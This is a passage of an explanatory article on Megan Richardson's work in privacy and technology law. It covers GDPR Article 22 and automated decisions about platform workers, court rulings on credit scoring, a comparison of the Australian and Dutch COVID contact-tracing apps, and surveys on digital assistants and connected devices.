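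Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The company has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the fine survives, it will be the strongest support so far for the article's view of Article 22 as a collective tool. But the drivers' complaint led to a punishment for past decisions, while Richardson and her co-authors want a dialogue in which workers help shape the system.

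### Should there be a right to a human decision?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, doubts that the general right in Article 22 should exist. Credit, healthcare, public services and employment raise different problems, so a single rule for all of them is likely to be too vague in some settings and too detailed in others. Human review can also make decisions worse, such as when a tired employee overrides an accurate medical test.

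Adams-Prassl would ban some automated decisions, such as dismissals. For others, people could help shape the system before its use, challenge individual decisions afterwards, and rely on regular reviews of the whole system.

This is a serious objection to a general right to a human decision, but a weaker one to social dialogue. Involving people before a system is put into use is close to what Clifford, Goldenfein, Jiménez and Richardson want from consultation. The main disagreement is over whether one general right should support all these arrangements. A general right would cover people for whom no legislature has yet written special rules, but it would leave some uncertainty about what it requires.

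### The Platform Work Directive

The article treats the EU's Platform Work Directive, then still a proposal, as a more specific version of Article 22. The 2021 proposal would have required platforms to explain their automated systems, monitor the systems' effects on working conditions and provide human review of significant decisions. Platforms would also have had to consult workers' representatives, or the workers themselves if they had none, before introducing a new system or substantially changing an existing one. A platform with more than 500 workers in a country would have had to pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise the workers or their representatives.

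The authors expected the Directive to reduce the problem with the word "solely", because the proposal also covered decisions that a system only supported. The final version, which the EU adopted in October 2024, goes further for the most serious decisions. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account, whether or not the account holder is an employee. This rule would have covered the Uber deactivations directly. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law.

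Clifford and colleagues were less hopeful about consultation. The proposal's right to social dialogue covered only workers with an employment relationship, which left out many of the people who most needed it. They thought Article 22 could fill part of this gap. They also worried that consultation might smooth over conflict between platforms and workers without giving workers real influence. They noted that the proposal did not address changing pay rates set by algorithms, which may affect a driver's weekly income more than the rules on suspension.

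Their doubts seem justified, because a platform can fulfil a duty to consult its drivers and still introduce the system it had already chosen. Weimar works councils at least had a legal role in hiring and dismissal. A right of social dialogue would need some comparable power, such as a right to delay a system or take a dispute to arbitration, but the article does not specify one.

### Beyond workers and beyond the EU

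The article's broadest claim is that the right could become autonomous, meaning it would cover everyone affected by automated decisions, not just workers. It cites other EU laws that mention such decisions, including a 2019 consumer directive that requires traders to tell customers when an algorithm has personalised a price. But that directive only imposes a duty to inform, and the article describes its own conclusion as speculative.

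The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened Article 22 for consumers. Its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The agency could say it only supplied scores, and a bank could say its staff made the decisions, which would leave the applicant without a remedy. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This supports the authors' flexible reading of "solely". Adams-Prassl thinks the ruling added to the confusion, and it does leave unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score.

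In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the secret against the person's right to information.

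Legislation has been less favourable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the exception easier to use, though the safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain. The United Kingdom had narrowed its own version earlier that year. British law now defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, much as De Hert and Lazcoz wanted, but keeps the general restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For most other significant decisions, people have safeguards such as human review.

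Australia, where Richardson works, has a much weaker rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and the kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty extends to programs that contribute substantially and directly to a human's decision, so it avoids the difficulty with "solely". But it gives people no right to an explanation of their own case, to human review or to a say in how the system works.

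## Case studies and a survey of technologies in use

Richardson has also studied how particular technologies work in practice, with co-authors from information science and consumer law. The main subjects are two contact-tracing apps, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and internet-connected household devices.

### Two contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments hoped that phone apps would find contacts whom infected people had forgotten or never knew. In *Contact-Tracing Technologies and the Problem of Trust*, Bosua, Clifford and Richardson (2023) compared Australia's COVIDSafe app with the Dutch CoronaMelder. They concluded that the Dutch government consulted more widely and considered more rights in its impact assessments. In their view, this produced a better-designed app that people trusted more.

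Both apps used Bluetooth to detect nearby phones, but they differed in who found out about a contact. COVIDSafe was centralised. Users registered with details including a phone number. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the app's log, health officials could see the contacts and ring them.

According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), CoronaMelder needed no registration and gave each phone a random code that changed every 15 minutes. It looked for encounters of more than 15 minutes at less than two metres. A user who tested positive got a key from the municipal health service and entered it to upload the phone's codes from the last 14 days. Other users' phones regularly downloaded these codes, checked them against their own logs and warned their owners of a match.

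The Dutch design protects privacy better, but it cuts the app off from manual tracing, as Sydney Business Insights' *Contact tracing tech* points out. Dutch tracers could not phone contacts detected only by the app, and Australian tracers could do so only because the government collected a record of who had met whom.

### How the two governments assessed the apps

In Australia, the law firm Maddocks completed a privacy impact assessment of the COVIDSafe app on 24 April 2020, two days before the app's launch. According to *Maddocks advises the Australian Government on privacy aspects of the COVIDSafe app*, an account by the law firm network Advoc, a comparable assessment normally takes at least six weeks, and Maddocks had far less. That can't have left much time for consulting the public.

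Greenleaf and Kemp, in *Australia's 'COVIDSafe App'*, found five deficiencies in transparency and suggested nine kinds of improvement to the legal rules, though they thought many of the main problems could be fixed. Parliament added other protections on 15 May 2020, when it passed a special privacy law for the app that also made it an offence to force anyone to use it. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, later found in *COVIDSafe Assessment 3* that the app had a clear privacy policy and that the government was taking reasonable steps to tell users what it collected.

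In April 2020 the Dutch Ministry of Health had seven teams compete on YouTube to develop an app, a contest that campaigners, academics, technical experts and the press attacked. The government changed course after weeks of pressure, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes Bits of Freedom, one of the critics. The ministry tested the new app in several regions that summer and launched it nationally in October. When the government proposed the national launch, the Rathenau Instituut asked in *Considerations arising from the letter to parliament on the introduction of 'CoronaMelder'* whether the app would be effective enough to be proportionate.

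The Dutch impact assessments covered a range of rights, while the Maddocks assessment was about privacy. A privacy assessment covers questions such as who may see a list of contacts, and a wider one can also cover what happens to people who don't own a smartphone.

If EDRi is right, the Dutch government consulted widely partly because campaigners forced it to. A country with weaker campaign groups might have launched whatever won the contest. This makes the Dutch case a stronger argument for a legal right to take part than it would be if the government had consulted by choice.

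### Did the Dutch app do better?

A study of all adult cases in New South Wales between May and November 2020 provides the clearest figures on COVIDSafe. According to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, the app detected only 15% of close contacts, and only 39% of the people it flagged were close contacts. It found 17 close contacts whom the tracers had missed, or 0.07% of all those recorded in the period. The tracers also spent extra time classifying the app's results. Selby (2021), in *The Efficacy, Equity and Externalities of Australia's COVIDSafe App*, concluded that problems of efficacy, equity, cybersecurity and privacy had stopped the app from helping much.

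CoronaMelder's effect is harder to measure because the app's design protected users' privacy by keeping the health service from seeing who had received a warning, so researchers had to model it. Boncz (2021), in *An Epidemiological Model for contact tracing with the Dutch CoronaMelder App*, estimated how many infections the app prevented in addition to those prevented by manual tracing, assuming that people quarantined immediately after a warning. *Value of risk-contact data from digital contact monitoring apps* (2025) also had to estimate how many people were using the app at any time, since many who downloaded it later stopped using it.

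CoronaMelder had over 5.8 million downloads in 606 days, equal to about a third of the Dutch population. The review of the New South Wales study cites an estimate that 44% of Australians used COVIDSafe. These figures don't show that people trusted the Dutch app more, or that trust made it more popular. The comparison is also limited, because the two figures measure different things and people may install an app they distrust if their government urges them to.

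Both apps were also limited by uptake, because an app can record a meeting only when both phones are running it. If 44% of people use it and they mix evenly with everyone else, it can record about 19% of meetings (0.44 × 0.44). If a third use it, it can record about 11%. This helps explain why Bosua and colleagues call the benefits marginal compared with manual tracing, especially in marginalised communities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that people without digital access or skills could not use such apps.

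*The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* compared representative samples from before and after the launch of COVIDSafe. Acceptance of tracing technology was widespread beforehand, but far fewer people then used the app than the earlier answers had suggested. Lack of trust may not be the main reason, since some of those who didn't use it may have been busy or had an old phone.

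A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of consultation from the effects of other differences. The Dutch launched their app almost six months later, during a second wave of infections, when Australia had far fewer cases. They could also use Apple and Google's contact-tracing system, which came out in May 2020 and works smoothly with a phone's Bluetooth. CoronaMelder may have been better designed mainly because it came later. Still, the comparison shows that a government can consult widely during a pandemic and produce a working app.

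### A say in impact assessments

Bosua and her co-authors want to turn the Dutch practice into a right for people to take part fully in the impact assessment of a system that would use their data. This would extend the right of social dialogue, which Richardson and others based on Article 22 of the GDPR, to impact assessments. Article 22 itself protects people against certain automated decisions but gives them no say in how an organisation designs or introduces a system.

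Another part of the GDPR, Article 35(9), already contains a weak version of such a right. It requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned when they assess risky data processing, but only "where appropriate", so an organisation that doesn't want to ask can usually justify not doing so.

A stronger right would have to specify who may take part. Bosua and colleagues propose it for "data rights subjects", which clearly includes anyone whose phone runs the app. A person without a smartphone gives the app no data, but is worse off if the government moves money from manual tracing to the app. On a narrow reading of the proposal, this person could not take part.

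The article's more basic claim is that rights rest on dignity and liberty, and that governments should respect those rights in a pandemic whether or not doing so increases trust. Richardson contrasted dignity and liberty in her early chapter on celebrity privacy, but here she and her co-authors rely on both.

This claim makes the argument depend much less on the comparison of the two apps, because people would have a right to consultation even if it didn't increase trust. The harder objection is that if consultation delays a useful app for months, some people will catch the disease in the meantime, and their rights count too. COVIDSafe found so few extra contacts that a few months' delay would have done little harm, but a government can't know that in advance.

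### A survey on digital assistants

*The AI pretenders* (May 2022), by Paterson, Maker, Richardson and Clifford, reported early results from a survey of 1,000 Australians about digital assistants.

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Used a digital assistant or smart speaker frequently or occasionally | Just over half |
| Non-users | Gave privacy as one reason for not using one | Just under 30% |
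| Users | Were moderately concerned | Almost a third |
| Users | Were very or extremely concerned | Almost a quarter |
| Users | Worried about being overheard, secret recording or unknown storage | Nearly 50% |
| Users | Worried about having no control over their recordings | Just over 40% |
| Users | Did not know whether they could change the privacy settings | 65.5% |
| Users | Thought they could do nothing to change the settings | 11.1% |

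Going by the last two rows, at most 23.4% of users knew they could change their settings. Yet such settings exist, at least now. Amazon told the Australian broadcaster SBS that owners of its Echo speakers can delete their recordings or choose not to have them saved after processing.

The team did not explain in the article how it chose its respondents, and it does not seem to have published fuller results. If the sample was random, the 65.5% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, since only about half of the 1,000 respondents were users. But if the team recruited online, for example, the sample may have included too few people who avoid technology, which the margin of error would not reflect.

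The answers also don't show what people did. Someone who doesn't know whether a setting exists may never have looked for it and need a reminder, or may have got lost in the menus and need a better one. The gap between Australians' answers about tracing apps and their use of COVIDSafe suggests that stated worries don't reliably predict behaviour either.

### Should assistants sound less human?

Paterson and colleagues worry that people who talk to a lifelike assistant will trust it too much, disclose more than they should, and perhaps neglect security precautions. The assistant sounds friendly, but its owner may not understand who operates it or where the recordings go. Paterson and colleagues also argue that misleading people is morally objectionable because it treats them as a means to someone else's ends.

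The authors accept that most people know Alexa is not a person, as a company could argue in reply, but they doubt that this knowledge protects people much. Companies work hard to make the voice sound natural, and some users have apparently proposed marriage to Alexa. A notice in the small print that the assistant is a machine may do little to counter this impression, because many people will not read or understand it.

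Later survey evidence gives some support to the point about small print. OAIC's *introduction to privacy* reports that the privacy regulator surveyed 1,504 adults in 2026, and OAIC's *vignettes illustrating privacy experiences* reports that 69% of Australians said they often accept privacy policies without reading them. This evidence does not count against every kind of disclosure, because a short spoken statement such as "I am a computer program" might work better than a long policy.

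The authors suggest two changes to the design. An assistant could use its conversational skill to remind people to switch it off during private conversations or to update their passwords. Or its makers could give it a clunkier interface, so that users remember they are dealing with a machine. The two ideas conflict, since a reminder in a pleasant, natural voice could make the assistant seem more considerate and so more trustworthy. A clunky interface would also inconvenience blind people who rely on voice control. The authors want companies to consult users about any changes, which would help reveal such problems.

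The survey did not test this argument. Its published results cover use, worries and settings, but do not compare lifelike assistants with mechanical ones. A proper test would give similar people assistants that differ only in how human they sound, then compare what each group discloses. The authors say that too little is known about how humanlike bots affect trust. The question matters more now that Amazon's Alexa offers generative AI, which can converse much more naturally than the assistants of 2022.

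Paterson and her co-authors end by suggesting that less trust in assistants might be a good thing, while the contact-tracing article expresses hope for more trust in public technology. These positions are compatible if people should trust a system only as far as it deserves. On that view, a rise in trust is not a success in itself, and a government should first show that its app protects people.

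### Warnings from connected devices

The idea of a device that reminds its owner about privacy goes back to an earlier project on the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects, such as baby monitors and fitness trackers, that collect data and send it online. Bosua, Clark and colleagues (2017) argued in *Intelligent warning systems* that traditional forms of consent are inadequate for such devices. In a longer book chapter, also called *Intelligent Warning Systems*, the same team described its interviews and proposed an app called DataMind.

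The team interviewed 14 users and 10 designers or software engineers in Melbourne, for an hour each, between October 2015 and April 2016. In April 2017 it held two focus groups with 11 users and 6 designers or engineers. Most users wanted to know more about where their data went and to have more control over it. Several designers agreed, and one said that it "all comes down to money". Participants generally saw little value in standard consent terms, which one described as about ten pages of fine print that nobody reads.

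DataMind users would register their devices, set the level of risk they accept for different flows of data, and receive a warning when a device did something riskier. The team called these warnings nudges, meaning prompts that steer people without forcing them. It acknowledged that nudges can be coercive, and tried to reduce that danger by letting users build in their own preferences.

The focus groups only weakly confirm the interview findings. Four people took part in both, and the team chose the other participants for their knowledge of or interest in privacy and security, which made them likely to want more control. DataMind was only a mock-up with three illustrative scenarios, so it cannot show whether people would heed its warnings. In the later survey, most users of digital assistants didn't know whether they could change their privacy settings, which suggests that people may also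 have difficulty choosing their own risk levels, as DataMind asks them to do.

In *Towards responsive regulation of the Internet of Things*, Richardson, Bosua and colleagues (2017) drew on the same project to recommend changing Australian regulation to encourage designers to build minimum standards of transparency and control into devices. This seems more promising than warnings alone, because a baby monitor that is secure when it leaves the factory also protects parents who ignore warnings and never choose any settings.

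### Data on diversity in computer science

Richardson also contributed to a 2022 article on using public data to measure diversity among computer science researchers. The University of Melbourne lists it with the subtitle "A critical data governance perspective". Such studies often require guessing researchers' gender or ethnicity from their names or photographs. These guesses can help reveal that a field excludes people, but they are sensitive inferences, and the researchers may never have agreed to them.
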